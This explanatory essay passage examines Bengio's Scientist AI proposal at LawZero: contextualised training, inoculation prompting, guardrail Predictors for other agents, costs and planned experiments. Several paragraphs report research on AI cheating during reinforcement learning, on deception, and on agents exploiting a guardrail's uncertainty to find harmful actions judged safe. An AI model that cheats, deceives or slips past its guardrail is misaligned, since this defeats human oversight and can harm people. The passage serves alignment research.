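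### Do networks learn differently when the data name a source?

Ordinary networks can use information about sources, as Geva and colleagues' models did with the identity of each worker. Contextualisation also needs a network that keeps what a source says separate from what is true. The "quirky" models often did this, but they were trained on correct answers attributed to Alice, and Scientist AI would have no equivalent set of correct answers for most questions about people and society.

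In Canavan and colleagues' test, the professor's answers misled most methods for finding the truth, although the text stated whose answers they were. This suggests that naming the source isn't enough by itself to separate what people say from what is true. The result doesn't refute Bengio's proposal, because the models had ordinary pretraining, with no special form for facts.

Inoculation prompting attaches a different kind of information, a prompt that asks for or permits the bad behaviour that training encourages. Developers leave this prompt out when they deploy the model. The prompt explains the behaviour, much as an employer's interests might explain what Lee wrote, so training puts less pressure on the model to behave that way in general.

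In Jose and Stastny's experiments on cheating, permission to cheat worked when it came during reinforcement learning, but not when it came from documents beforehand. One possible reason is that the explanation has to accompany the behaviour. If so, that is encouraging for contextualisation, which attaches a source to every record. But inoculation prompting only tries to limit how far a behaviour spreads, while a Predictor should not imitate the behaviour at all. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that models become more likely to misbehave after training on text that mentions the misbehaviour, and expects contextualisation to prevent this.

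### Can it keep up?

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay written before the 2026 paper, doubts that a system can understand the world without acting in it. If patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may be helping them, or healthier patients may be more likely to take it. An experiment can separate these explanations, but the Predictor can't run one. The essay concludes that LawZero will always be behind developers who let their AI explore. It also argues that training on human text brings back the risk of a model playing a malicious character, a risk that contextualisation should remove.

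A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, such as assuming that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The data would also include the results of other people's experiments. Bengio adds that a good Predictor can estimate how informative each possible experiment would be, so people or a separate agent could run the most useful ones. He also expects Scientist AI to be more capable than ordinary models of the same size, because it would learn causes that stay the same when circumstances change. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, so this remains a prediction.

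LawZero first wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail for other companies' agents. A small Predictor may be too weak, because a more capable agent could find harmful actions that the Predictor wrongly judges safe. Bengio accepts that this might happen if the agent is trained separately. He eventually wants to train the agent and its guardrail as one network, and to keep the agent from exploiting cases where the guardrail is uncertain. He says similar mathematics would make such an agent safe, but the 2026 theorem does not cover this kind of agent.

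Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because it can use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. A company that wanted an equally capable guardrail for its existing agent would therefore need roughly twice the computing power. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments. He thought that would pay for a demonstration, but that a full-scale model would cost billions. He expected the engineering to take the next year or two, which he acknowledged might be too slow.

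He described two kinds of planned experiment. In one, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would take a larger existing model and continue its training with contextualised data and the new objective. This is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. LawZero hopes that deception will decrease as this training continues, without any loss of ability.

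The loss of ability may be hard to measure. LawZero had already found that most of the open models it tried scored lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. He reported no results on honesty.
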